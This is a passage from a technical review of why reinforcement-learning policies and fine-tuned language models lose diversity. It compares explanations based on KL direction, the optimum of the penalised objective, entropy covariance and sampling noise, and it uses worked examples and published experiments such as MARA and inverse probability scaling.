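The sharpening also reduces what the agent gains from each update. Ghosh and colleagues prove that moving to the REINFORCE target raises the average reward by the variance of the reward divided by its mean. In the three-action example, the first update adds 0.058 and the eleventh adds only 0.002, because by then nearly all the actions the agent takes earn the same reward. They conclude that deterministic policies are dangerous because they stall learning, even if they perform well. This danger applies to the algorithm with the forward projection and comes from the improvement step.

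### What a penalised language model is trained towards

For language models, GX-Chen and colleagues make the case about the objective in more detail. They treat a whole answer y as a single action and ask what the policy would look like if training succeeded perfectly. With the usual reference penalty, the algebra is the same as for PPO's projection, and the objective equals

β ln Z − β KL(π || G), where G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

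Since Z does not depend on the policy, the best policy is G itself. Z also cancels when we compare two answers:

ln [G(y₁) / G(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

The first term on the right is the reference model's preference between the answers, and the second is the gap in reward, magnified by 1/β.

If both answers are equally likely under the reference model, the reward term alone sets their relative probability. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 (e) times as likely. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, the same gap makes it about 2.7 × 10⁴³ (e¹⁰⁰) times as likely. A reward model's scores are rarely accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify odds that large.

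Raising β makes the policy less deterministic, but also more likely to choose poor actions. In the three-action example, β = 0.144 makes the first action only twice as likely as the second, with probabilities (0.653, 0.327, 0.020). The policy now chooses the poor third action 2% of the time, whereas at β = 0.001 it practically never does.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue formally that training cannot collapse to a deterministic policy, because if the reference model gives every action some probability, so does the best policy. This is strictly true of the optimum, but an action with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice. The guarantee is useful only when β is large enough to keep the probabilities well above that.

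The ratio formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model, because the reward term is zero. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.50, another 0.05, and wrong answers the remaining 0.45. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. Lowering β further pushes the probability of wrong answers toward zero, but the odds between the correct ones stay at ten to one.

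*SAGE* (2026) derives the same neglect of rare correct answers and attributes it to the reverse-KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty, like the reverse one, preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers, so switching to forward KL would not remove this bias.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes and a separate logit for each. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely when their log ratio is zero, which happens at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the more likely peak did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. When β is far enough from 0.132, the policy has one peak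 even though the reward has two.

### Why a forward penalty is not a forward projection

A natural response is to put the reference model first in the penalty and hope for mass-covering behaviour. A forward KL from a fixed target h has the negative gradient Σ h(y) ∇ ln π(y), so the weights on the answers stay the same throughout training. The gradient of a reward with a forward penalty is

Σ [π(y) R(y) + β π_ref(y)] ∇ ln π(y)

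Here the weights contain the policy multiplied by the reward, so they change as the policy changes. A fixed h can replace them only when all rewards are equal. The penalty pulls the policy towards covering the reference model, but the objective still includes the expected reward, which is linear in the policy.

A true forward-KL gradient towards G requires samples from G, which are usually impractical to draw. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering a model's answers and training on the best ones approximates this gradient.

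GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) extend the claim in the conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that, under common settings, a KL penalty in either direction tends to define a target concentrated on one high-reward region, regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

The three-action example supports this only in part. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.001, the forward penalty's optimum is about (0.996, 0.003, 0.001), which is nearly deterministic. But the first action is only about 300 times as likely as the second, so an agent would still try the second about once in every 300 attempts. Under the reverse penalty, the first action is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the second. The slower decay in probability under the forward penalty would also fit the suggestion in *Future-KL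 Regularized GRPO* that a forward penalty keeps entropy higher. So the direction of the penalty can matter substantially for exploration, even when both optima look nearly deterministic.

### Changing the reward instead of the divergence

If the target causes the collapse, then a better target should prevent it without any change to the direction of the KL. GX-Chen and colleagues built such a target with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It works as follows:

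1. Choose a reward threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in a batch, take the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, z.
3. Leave the rewards below the threshold alone, and replace the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + β ln [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].

The extra term cancels the reference model's bias. Substituting the new reward into π_ref(y) exp(R/β) gives π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β) for every good answer, so they all have the same probability under the target. In the example with two correct answers at 0.50 and 0.05, the rarer answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.23 at β = 0.1, and the target gives both answers equal probability.

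In their simplest language-model test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up always giving the same number. With MARA, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often and still used the correct format.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative questions, with a reward model scoring the answers. The comparison included Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, and RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE. The table shows the reward from a second model not used in training, the number of distinct answers, and a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning.

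| Model | Second model's reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA raised the reward, but its effect on diversity is less clear. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so the reverse-penalty version is not clearly better than GRPO on that measure, and its semantic diversity is slightly lower than GRPO's. The forward-penalty version did best on the first two measures. This is slight evidence against the view that the KL direction is unimportant, although this result too concerns the penalty, not the projection.

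In a third test, a model designed drug-like molecules and was scored by how many different ones exceeded a reward threshold. On two tasks with two thresholds each, MARA found 4% to 12% more than REINVENT, an established method. Two of the four increases were statistically significant. At the higher threshold, MARA also needed about 10% fewer reward evaluations to find its first 100 good molecules. MARA's molecules were not consistently more varied in structure, and REINVENT's were significantly more varied on one measure.

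MARA shows that changing the reward can restore variety without removing the reverse KL. The random-number task shows this most clearly, because its two good answers are known in advance and have exactly equal rewards. The other tests suggest that the benefit is smaller when there are many good answers and the threshold is a matter of judgement.

### Feedback from the policy's own probabilities

The optimum says nothing about how a policy gets there. Sinha and colleagues study the path, for an agent that chooses among a few outcomes and has one logit for each. The agent follows the exact gradient of expected reward in continuous time, with no sampling noise. Each logit then rises at the rate p·a, where p is the outcome's probability and a its advantage. The log ratio of two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

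d/dt ln (p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Because of the factor p, an outcome that is already common under the policy receives more of the updates, and if its advantage is positive, those updates make it even more common. In the three-action example with equal probabilities, the log ratio of action 1's probability to action 2's initially grows at about 0.033 per unit of time (0.067 − 0.033).

According to the paper's abstract, the log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward, so it diverges exponentially. The theorem supports this only while the two outcomes are equally likely. As one action becomes more likely, the policy's average reward approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage shrinks. When the action probabilities are (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the advantage of action 1 is 0.003, and the log ratio grows at a tenth of its initial rate. The policy still approaches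 determinism, but its approach slows down.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that outcomes with equal rewards collapse onto one. Under the exact gradient, they are right if the policy can also choose a worse outcome, but not if the equal outcomes are the only ones, because then every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. For example, with rewards of (1, 1, 0.5) and a starting policy of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), both good outcomes start with an advantage of 0.15, but the more likely one gains faster. Its odds against the other good outcome rise from 1.3 to about 2.6 by the time the poor outcome has fallen to 1%, after about 140 units of time. The odds keep growing without limit, but more and more slowly, and take about 4,400 units to reach ten to one.

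The expected reward is the same however the policy divides probability between the tied outcomes, so it cannot be the whole cause of this drift. The drift also depends on following the gradient with respect to softmax logits. A full REINFORCE update has the same objective, but it multiplies the probabilities of tied actions by the same factor and leaves their odds unchanged. Part of what Sinha and colleagues attribute to the objective therefore comes from how the agent optimises it.

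Their claim that collapse is independent of entropy regularisation needs a similar qualification. The theorem assumes that the objective is expected reward alone, and an entropy bonus changes the objective. At τ = 0.1, the optimum in the three-action example again puts probability 0.727 on the first action. A small bonus may still be too weak to keep much variety.

### Cancelling the feedback

Sinha and colleagues remove the factor p by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, a correction they call inverse probability scaling. The agent treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Each logit then moves at the rate

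r_i − p_i Σ r

This is zero when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. With rewards equal to Q in the three-action example, the policy settles at (0.417, 0.375, 0.208).

From equal probabilities, REINFORCE's first target is also the reward-proportional distribution. REINFORCE then multiplies by Q again and its target keeps sharpening, while the scaled version's target stays fixed. The quantity that Sinha and colleagues use to prove convergence is, apart from a constant, the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. Their remedy for the objective is thus a forward projection onto a fixed target. But since this policy can represent the target, a completed reverse projection would give the same result. The remedy prevents the collapse because the target no longer includes the old policy.

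A reward-proportional policy keeps taking poor actions if they earn some reward. In this example, it takes the worst action a fifth of the time and earns an average reward of 0.858, compared with 1.0 for the deterministic policy. The problem disappears when wrong answers earn zero, because the policy then gives them zero probability.

Most of the experiments use rewards of that kind. Sinha and colleagues added the correction to GRPO and trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on puzzles that have several valid solutions. They scored the trained model by the share of all valid solutions it produced.

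| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, though the causal-graph figure is the best of fifteen combinations of settings. The correction has to estimate how common each outcome is from a group of samples, and with only four samples per group, the model recovered 17.6% of the causal graphs, hardly more than plain GRPO.

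On one of the two molecule tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues used, the scaled version found 7,371 molecules above the lower threshold, and REINVENT found 5,695. On the other, the scaled version found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. The second comparison is hard to interpret because REINVENT found 5,433 molecules on that task in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the settings must have differed considerably.

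A small grid experiment separates the quality of an outcome from how easy it is to reach. Two destinations have the same reward, but 35 paths lead to the first and 7 to the second. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but then went to the first almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. The policy trained with the scaled version continued to visit both at similar rates. If all paths start out about equally likely, the first destination initially gets about 83% of visits, so GRPO strengthened the existing bias rather than just preserving it.

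Sinha and colleagues say that the remedy does not apply directly to methods with a learned value function, which PPO usually has, because their updates use value estimates rather than the frequencies of outcomes.

### The reply from the direction view

Researchers still blame the reversed KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes language models less diverse because it implicitly fits a target with reverse KL, which is mode-seeking and so concentrates on some of the target's likely regions. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) treats the divergence as a neglected key to the problem of models becoming more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts.

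Proponents' best reply to the argument from the optimum is that training does not reach that optimum. Chan and colleagues note that a network can rarely produce the exact greedy policy in every state, and a restricted policy can converge to different solutions under the two KL directions. PPO also takes many steps on each batch, so the equality at the first step need not hold for the rest of the update. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mainly describes the final optimum, which is why they tested whether MARA also helps when training stops early.

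This reply is strong when the target is spread out and the policy misses part of it. It is much weaker when PPO runs without an entropy bonus, or when β is 0.001 and rewards differ by 0.1, because the target is then almost a single point and the forward projection would concentrate there too.

The objective is a weaker explanation for policies that become deterministic too early or settle on an inferior action. Always taking action 2 earns 0.9, so an agent that collapses there has failed to maximise expected reward. Ties are similarly hard to explain. In the random-number task, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the untrained model already preferred, and this implies that a few settled on 2. For a given β, every run had the same reward, reference model and target, and that target favoured 1, so something that differed between runs must have led those few to settle on 2.

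## The case that sampled gradient steps cause determinism

Runs with the same reward, reference model and target can still differ in the actions the agent samples. The third explanation is therefore that the updates themselves cause collapse. The average update lowers the entropy of a policy that already favours good actions, even with exact gradients. Sampling adds noise, which can lower entropy even when the average update is zero.

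### How one step changes entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the central result in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open language models without a reference penalty, using GRPO, REINFORCE and a third algorithm. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training.

The derivation starts with a small update to the policy in one state. The probabilities still sum to one afterwards, so their changes sum to zero, and the entropy changes by

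ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ(a) ln π(a)

Each Δπ(a) is about π(a) Δln π(a). Since Δln π averages zero under the policy, the sum is a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δln π)

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves this identity without assuming a particular algorithm. The algorithm only determines Δln π. Cui and colleagues' best-known formula is for the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, not by how far the parameters move. For a softmax policy with one logit per action, it adds ηA(a) to each logit, where η is the step size. The advantages average zero, so ln π(a) also changes by about ηA(a), which gives

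ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, A)

Entropy falls when the likelier actions tend to have the higher advantages. The table applies the formula to the three-action example.

| Policy | Advantages | Covariance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.07, −0.03, −0.43 | +0.091 | falls |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.20, 0.10, −0.30 | 0 | no first-order change |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.37, 0.27, −0.13 | −0.140 | rises |

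With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0091 from the first policy. The actual step lowers it from 0.802 to 0.793.

The covariance in the middle row is zero only before the first step. That step makes the good actions more likely, so the covariance is positive from then on. Even the policy in the last row ends up deterministic. If Q stays fixed and the agent takes many small steps, the policy's entropy rises from 0.80 to about 1.09 as the poor action's probability drops to 0.32. The entropy then falls towards zero.

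The covariance formula does not require sampling. The steps follow the exact gradient of expected reward, so the formula describes how the objective's preference for a deterministic policy takes effect over time, not a separate cause. The formula also does not depend on the mode-seeking direction of the KL. A natural gradient step multiplies each probability by exp(ηQ) and rescales, which with η = 1/τ gives the target that MPO fits with forward KL.

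### The version for ordinary policy gradients

Most agents do not use the natural gradient. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive the change in entropy for an ordinary policy gradient step. Write L(a) for ln π(a) minus its average under the policy, and u(a) for the gradient ∇ ln π(a). Their Theorem 1 is

ΔH ≈ −η × average of A(a) L(a′) u(a)·u(a′)

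The average is over two actions, a and a′, drawn independently from the policy. The product u(a)·u(a′) measures how much a step that raises the probability of a also raises the probability of a′. This effect can be large in a network whose actions share parameters.

Corollary 1 simplifies this by assuming that the product is zero for any two different actions and that u has about the same length for every action. Then

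ΔH is proportional to −average of π(a) A(a) L(a)

The first assumption cannot hold exactly. The average of u under the policy is always zero, so if the vectors for different actions were at right angles, every u would be zero and the policy could not change. Petrenko and colleagues also derive the formula without this assumption for a softmax policy with separate logits, where it holds to first order.

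The formula differs from the natural gradient version by the extra factor π(a). In the three-action example, the average is 0.023 at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and −0.043 at (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the same signs as under the natural gradient. But the extra factor changes which action contributes most. At (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the rare poor action accounts for 71% of the fall under the natural gradient but only 28% under the ordinary one, where about two thirds comes from reinforcing action 1, which is already common.

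Petrenko and colleagues conclude that an agent can lose entropy even if it collects fresh data for every update, provided its initial policy already favours the actions that earn reward. Language models often start this way. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*).

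### Rare actions get few chances

The factor π(a) can also make a policy more certain of the wrong action. Suppose the agent in the three-action example prefers the second-best action, with probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Action 1 has an advantage of 0.115, nearly eight times action 2's advantage of 0.015. But π(a)A(a) is larger for action 2, so an ordinary gradient step of size 1 raises action 1's logit by 0.006 and action 2's by 0.014. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, action 2 is more likely than before and action 1 is less likely.

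With exact gradients this would be temporary. Once action 3 had almost disappeared, action 2 would be worse than the policy's average, so its advantage would turn negative. An agent learning from samples may take much longer to recover. In a batch of 20 actions, it has a 36% chance of never trying action 1, and that chance grows as action 1 becomes rarer. The natural gradient removes the factor π(a) from the average update, but the agent still has to try action 1 to learn that it is better.

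Jin and colleagues describe the same feedback for a language model's tokens. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update makes it more likely and the other tokens less likely. The model samples likely tokens most often, so these updates raise their probability most often. Negative advantages tend to have the opposite effect, because likely tokens also receive most of the penalties.

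This feedback can explain why a policy settles on an inferior action, which the objective alone cannot. It could also explain why a few runs of the random-number task settled on 2. While a model still gives some invalid answers, a valid 2 gets a higher reward than average and becomes more likely, so a model that happens to sample 2 more often early in training could end up settling on it. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

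### Several updates on one batch

PPO's later steps on a batch use advantages estimated for the old policy. In a single state, the old and new advantages differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the average gradient if every action is represented in its correct proportion. Without clipping, each extra step would then equal a fresh policy gradient step. Real batches leave actions out, so this equivalence doesn't hold for them.

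Suppose the agent in the three-action example starts from equal probabilities and draws a batch of two actions, 2 and 3. Their advantages relative to the batch's average reward of 0.7 are +0.2 and −0.2. The table shows the effect of steps of size 1 without clipping.

| Update | New policy | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One step on the batch | 0.332, 0.367, 0.301 | 0.003 |
| Four steps on the batch | 0.304, 0.478, 0.217 | 0.052 |
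| Four steps with exact gradients | 0.418, 0.359, 0.223 | 0.032 |

The four gradient steps on the batch make the best action less likely, even though the agent has not tried it. If the agent had collected a fresh batch after the first step, it would have had another chance to try that action.

Petrenko and colleagues compared algorithms on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a language model completes tasks in simulated apps. RLOO, which collects a new batch for every update, had 4% more entropy at its best checkpoint than at the start. LOOP, which calculates advantages as RLOO does but adds PPO's probability ratios and repeated updates on each batch, had 53% less, and GRPO had 64% less. The difference between RLOO and LOOP suggests that repeated updates reduce entropy, though LOOP's clipping could also contribute.

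Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch directly, using GRPO on mathematics problems. The table shows the entropy at the end of training.

| Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These runs do not isolate the effect of outdated data. Jin and colleagues split each batch into smaller parts and made one update on each, so a run with four updates per batch also took four times as many steps as a run with one. Some of the extra fall in entropy may come from the additional training. They would need to compare runs with the same number of steps to separate the two effects.

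Extra updates can increase entropy. When Qwen was trained with a looser upper clipping limit, its entropy rose, and extra updates made it rise faster. Repeated updates seem to amplify whichever change in entropy is already under way.

### Noise that accumulates

In the examples so far, some actions earn more than others. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that sampling noise can lower entropy even when every action earns the same reward. Their simplest case is iterative self-distillation, in which a model samples its own answers, trains on them as if each had earned a reward of 1, and repeats. The average update is zero because the model is imitating itself.

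Suppose a policy has two actions, each with its own logit and a probability of 0.5. The agent samples one action and takes a gradient step of size 0.4 to make it more likely, which raises that action's probability to 0.599 and lowers the other's to 0.401. Averaged over the two possible samples, each action's probability is still 0.5, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.674 whichever action is sampled. The next sample comes from the new policy, so nothing pulls the policy back to 50/50.

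Huang and colleagues prove a general version for plain stochastic gradient descent. The parameters stay the same on average, so average entropy cannot rise if entropy is concave in the parameters along every possible step. Their bound on how much entropy falls per step grows with the square of the step size and shrinks as the number of samples increases. The covariance effect grows only in proportion to the step size, so with small steps and large batches, noise should matter less than covariance, except where the covariance is close to zero.

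The theorem's concavity condition fails for the two-action policy once one action's probability exceeds about 82%. When the probabilities are 95% and 5%, a step of size 0.4 raises average entropy from 0.1985 to 0.1997. Entropy falls a little in the 95% of cases where the agent samples the common action and rises a lot in the other 5%. The theorem therefore explains how a policy moves away from equal probabilities better than how it becomes almost deterministic. A policy can still stay nearly deterministic for a long time, because nearly every sample is the common action and barely changes the logits.

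Huang and colleagues tested self-distillation with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on school mathematics problems, using plain gradient descent, and found that entropy declined. They then reversed the sign, giving every answer a reward of −1. Common answers then receive most of the penalties, so the sampling feedback should raise entropy. The average update is still zero, and the noise remains. Entropy still trended downwards, with occasional large drops. This is the best evidence that noise lowers entropy by itself, though the runs used only one random seed.

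Their evidence for ordinary reinforcement learning is less direct. Using advantages in place of raw rewards makes gradient estimates less noisy without changing their average. In the three-action example with equal probabilities, it cuts the variance of a one-sample estimate from 0.442 to 0.016. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, runs with advantages lost less entropy than runs without them and reached similar rewards on the training data. The noise explanation predicts this, but they did not vary the noise on its own, for example by changing only the number of samples.

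Part of the fall in entropy during reinforcement learning comes from rising accuracy rather than noise. Huang and colleagues found that a model's wrong answers usually have several times the entropy of its correct ones. Total entropy therefore falls as accuracy improves, even if the correct answers remain as varied as before.

Their analysis also links the gradual loss of variety in self-distillation to noise from forward KL, the mass-covering direction, whereas collapse is usually associated with reverse KL. Self-distillation is a forward-KL fit, and when the policy already equals its target, a forward-KL gradient estimated from samples of the target is zero only on average. A sampled reverse-KL gradient is exactly zero in that case, because it weights each sample by the log ratio of the two distributions, which is zero when they are equal.

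### Testing the covariance formula

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance and the measured changes in entropy "matched exactly", and that the covariance was positive for most of training. Jin and colleagues, however, found generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the fall in entropy from step to step. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five ways and tested both the natural gradient and the ordinary gradient versions of the covariance.

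Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimiser is responsible. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. In the three-action example, AdamW's first step, ignoring weight decay, moves every logit by the same distance. The step lowers entropy at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) by as much as it raises entropy at (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), whereas the ordinary gradient formula predicts a change nearly twice as large in the second case. The formula therefore gets the signs right but the sizes wrong, which would weaken a correlation. Jin and colleagues did not repeat the runs with plain gradient descent, so their suggestion is untested.

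Measuring the covariance is also difficult. The formula covers all the actions available in one state, but a language model rarely sees exactly the same text twice and samples only one token each time. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares each token's log-probability and advantage with averages over whole responses, which mixes many states together. It also found that a small fraction of tokens dominated the total. The most extreme 0.01% had values above 11.5 or below −13.6, while most tokens were below 1 in absolute value. A few tokens can therefore change a batch's estimate considerably.

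A weak correlation between steps is compatible with the mechanism, because the formula could predict the overall trend correctly without predicting the size of each change. In other experiments, Jin and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing part of the update. All the runs in the table used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and made four updates per batch.

| Tokens used in training | Final entropy |
|---|---|
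| All | 0.018 |
| Only those with zero or positive advantages | 0.015 |
| Only those with zero or negative advantages | 0.884 |
| All except a few random ones with positive advantages | 0.058 |
| All except a few with high covariance | 0.209 |

Entropy stayed high when the model learned only from negative advantages, as the sampling feedback predicts. The last two runs left out the same proportion of tokens, but choosing them by covariance preserved more than three times as much entropy as choosing them at random from tokens with positive advantages. Covariance can therefore identify tokens that contribute heavily to the collapse, even if it predicts individual steps poorly.

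## What happens when the direction is swapped

If the reversed KL makes policies deterministic, an otherwise identical agent that projects with forward KL should stay more random. Comparing existing algorithms is a poor test because they differ in too many other ways, and researchers disagree about which direction some of them use. For example, Chan and colleagues list MPO as a reverse-KL method, while Ghosh and colleagues present it as a forward projection.

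Chan and colleagues ran a cleaner test using one algorithm in which they could swap the direction. Their agent learns action values, forms the target exp(Q/τ), and takes gradient steps that reduce either KL(μ || π) or KL(π || μ). The swap therefore changes the projection that Ghosh and colleagues blame. But the agent is closer to Soft Actor-Critic, which learns from stored past experience, than to PPO. It has no clipping, and it can estimate the value of any action, whereas PPO estimates advantages only for actions it has taken.

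### The two directions without entropy

Chan and colleagues derive the loss that each direction leaves as τ goes to zero, where a* is the best action:

reverse: −Σ π(a) Q(a)

forward: −ln π(a*)

Minimising the reverse loss is ordinary reward maximisation. The forward loss is the one used to train classifiers, with the best action as the correct label.

Both losses favour a deterministic policy, and the forward loss can sharpen the policy faster. In the three-action example, one gradient step of size 1 from equal probabilities gives (0.355, 0.344, 0.301) with the reverse loss and (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) with the forward loss. Step sizes are not strictly comparable between the two losses, but regardless of step size, the first reverse step makes the second-best action more likely, because it is better than average, while the forward step makes it less likely. This is because the forward loss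 trains the policy as a classifier, in which every action except the best is equally wrong, however close its value is to the best. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reversed KL to do the most harm without entropy regularisation, but in that case the forward projection pulls the policy more strongly towards a single action.

An exception arises when two actions tie for the highest value. The forward loss then averages −ln π over both, so it is lowest when the policy chooses each half the time. The reverse loss is the same however the policy splits its choices between the two, so it does not push the policy to keep choosing both.

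### Which direction guarantees improvement

With entropy regularisation, the two directions offer different guarantees. Let J_τ be the agent's expected total reward plus τ times its policy's entropy in each state it visits, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Chan and colleagues prove that

J_τ(π_new) − J_τ(π_old) = τ/(1 − γ) × average of [KL(π_old || μ) − KL(π_new || μ)]

Here μ is the target built from the old policy's values, and the average is over the states the new policy visits. The policy therefore improves exactly when its average reverse KL falls, even if the agent stops long before completing the projection. For a single decision, this is the identity behind PPO's objective.

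Reducing forward KL can make a policy worse. In the three-action example at τ = 0.1, the near-deterministic policy, (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), has a forward KL of 0.841, while the equal policy has 0.488. Moving from the first to the second would bring an agent closer to its target by this measure, but it would lower the average reward from 0.997 to 0.8 and J_τ from 1.003 to 0.910.

The counterexample in Chan and colleagues' proof has one state and two actions, with rewards of −1 and 1. The old policy almost always takes the good action, and the new policy almost always takes the bad one. The target gives the bad action some probability, so the old policy's forward KL goes to infinity as the old policy's probability of that action goes to zero. The new policy's forward KL stays fixed, so a sufficiently deterministic old policy has the larger forward KL despite being far better.

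This happens only if the old policy is very deterministic. At τ = 1, the target gives the bad action a probability of 12%. A new policy that takes that action 90% of the time has a lower forward KL than the old policy only if the old policy took it less than about once in 27 million choices.

This result supports part of Ghosh and colleagues' argument, since forward KL penalises near-determinism much more heavily than reverse KL. But the penalty is the same for a policy that has become deterministic by learning the right action.

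Completing the forward projection guarantees an improvement in J_τ if the policy can represent the target. Chan and colleagues also derive a condition under which partly reducing the forward KL is enough. In their tests on problems with five actions, meeting this condition took nearly the full reduction at many temperatures. They call the bound very conservative, so smaller reductions may often work.

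The reverse guarantee is also weaker in practice than it looks, because an agent's data come from the states the old policy visited. Chan and colleagues prove a version for those states, but it subtracts an error term of 4√2 V_max √d, where V_max bounds the value of any state and d bounds KL(π_new || π_old) in every state. If d is 0.02, about the size of the hopping robot's first PPO update, the error term is 0.8 V_max, which would usually far exceed the improvement. The bound still gives a reason to keep updates small, though one unrelated to the policy becoming deterministic.

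### Small decision problems

Chan and colleagues first compared the two directions on a single decision with a continuous action between −1 and 1. The reward peaked at 1 for an action of −0.5 and at 1.5 for an action of 0.5, and was almost zero for an action of 0. The policy was a Gaussian squashed to fit the range, so it had the same difficulty as the single Gaussian fitted to two peaks.

As in that example, the reverse loss had a local minimum near each peak, so an agent could get stuck on the lower peak. The forward loss had a single minimum, but that minimum can be a poor policy. As the temperature rose, the best forward-KL policy moved towards the worthless region between the peaks sooner than the best reverse-KL policy did. At high temperatures, even the best reverse-KL policy was centred there, because staying on one peak would have sacrificed too much entropy.

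The reverse loss still had two local minima at τ = 0, where the target is a single point at the higher peak and the loss is the negative of expected reward. A Gaussian on the lower peak gets stuck because any small move towards the higher peak lowers its expected reward. Reward maximisation alone can therefore produce a deterministic policy on the wrong action.

The second problem, Switch-Stay, has two states. Staying in the first gives a reward of 1 per step. Switching to the second gives a reward of −1, but staying there gives 2 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying in the first state forever has a return of 10, and switching has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, so the agent has to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In the continuous version, any positive action means "switch" and any other means "stay".

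For each temperature and direction, Chan and colleagues ran 1,000 policies from different starting points for 500 gradient steps, using exact action values. The reverse-KL policies converged slightly faster and usually ended closer to the best possible reward. At τ = 0, however, some of them converged to inferior solutions. The forward-KL policies ended with a larger standard deviation at every temperature, which is the randomness that the direction view predicts. (At τ = 0, part of the difference comes from how the experiment encoded the best action, as a random point in half the range.)

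When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled actions, reverse-KL policies ended at many more solutions, including poor ones they had not reached with exact gradients, even with 500 samples per update. Low temperatures made this worse. Forward-KL policies were much less sensitive to the number of samples. Sampling noise can therefore push an agent into poor local minima that exist only in the reverse loss.

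These experiments all used a Gaussian policy. Chan and colleagues also ran Switch-Stay with two discrete actions and a softmax policy, and found no significant difference between the two KL directions.

### Mazes and benchmarks

The larger experiments followed the same pattern. In a maze with continuous movements, the agent could leave by a nearby exit with a reward of 1,000 or a distant one with a reward of 100,000. The reward was -1 for each ordinary step and -10 for hitting a wall or an obstacle. The agents used neural networks and a Gaussian policy, and each setting had 30 runs.

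The agents trained with forward KL explored more. At temperatures of 10 and 100, they found the distant exit more often than the reverse-KL agents and went to the misleading one less. At lower temperatures they reached both exits more often than the reverse-KL agents, but both groups still took the misleading exit orders of magnitude more often than the distant one. At a temperature of 1,000, the two directions gave very similar results. The successful policies were still highly random after two million steps, and Chan and colleagues suggest lowering the temperature over time to fix this.

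In a 10-by-10 maze with four discrete moves, the difference almost disappeared. Chan and colleagues mapped which cells the agents visited at different stages of training, using 100 trajectories from each of 30 runs. At any given temperature, the maps for the two directions evolved almost identically. The reverse-KL agents did not stop exploring earlier, which they should have done if the reversed projection made discrete policies deterministic sooner.

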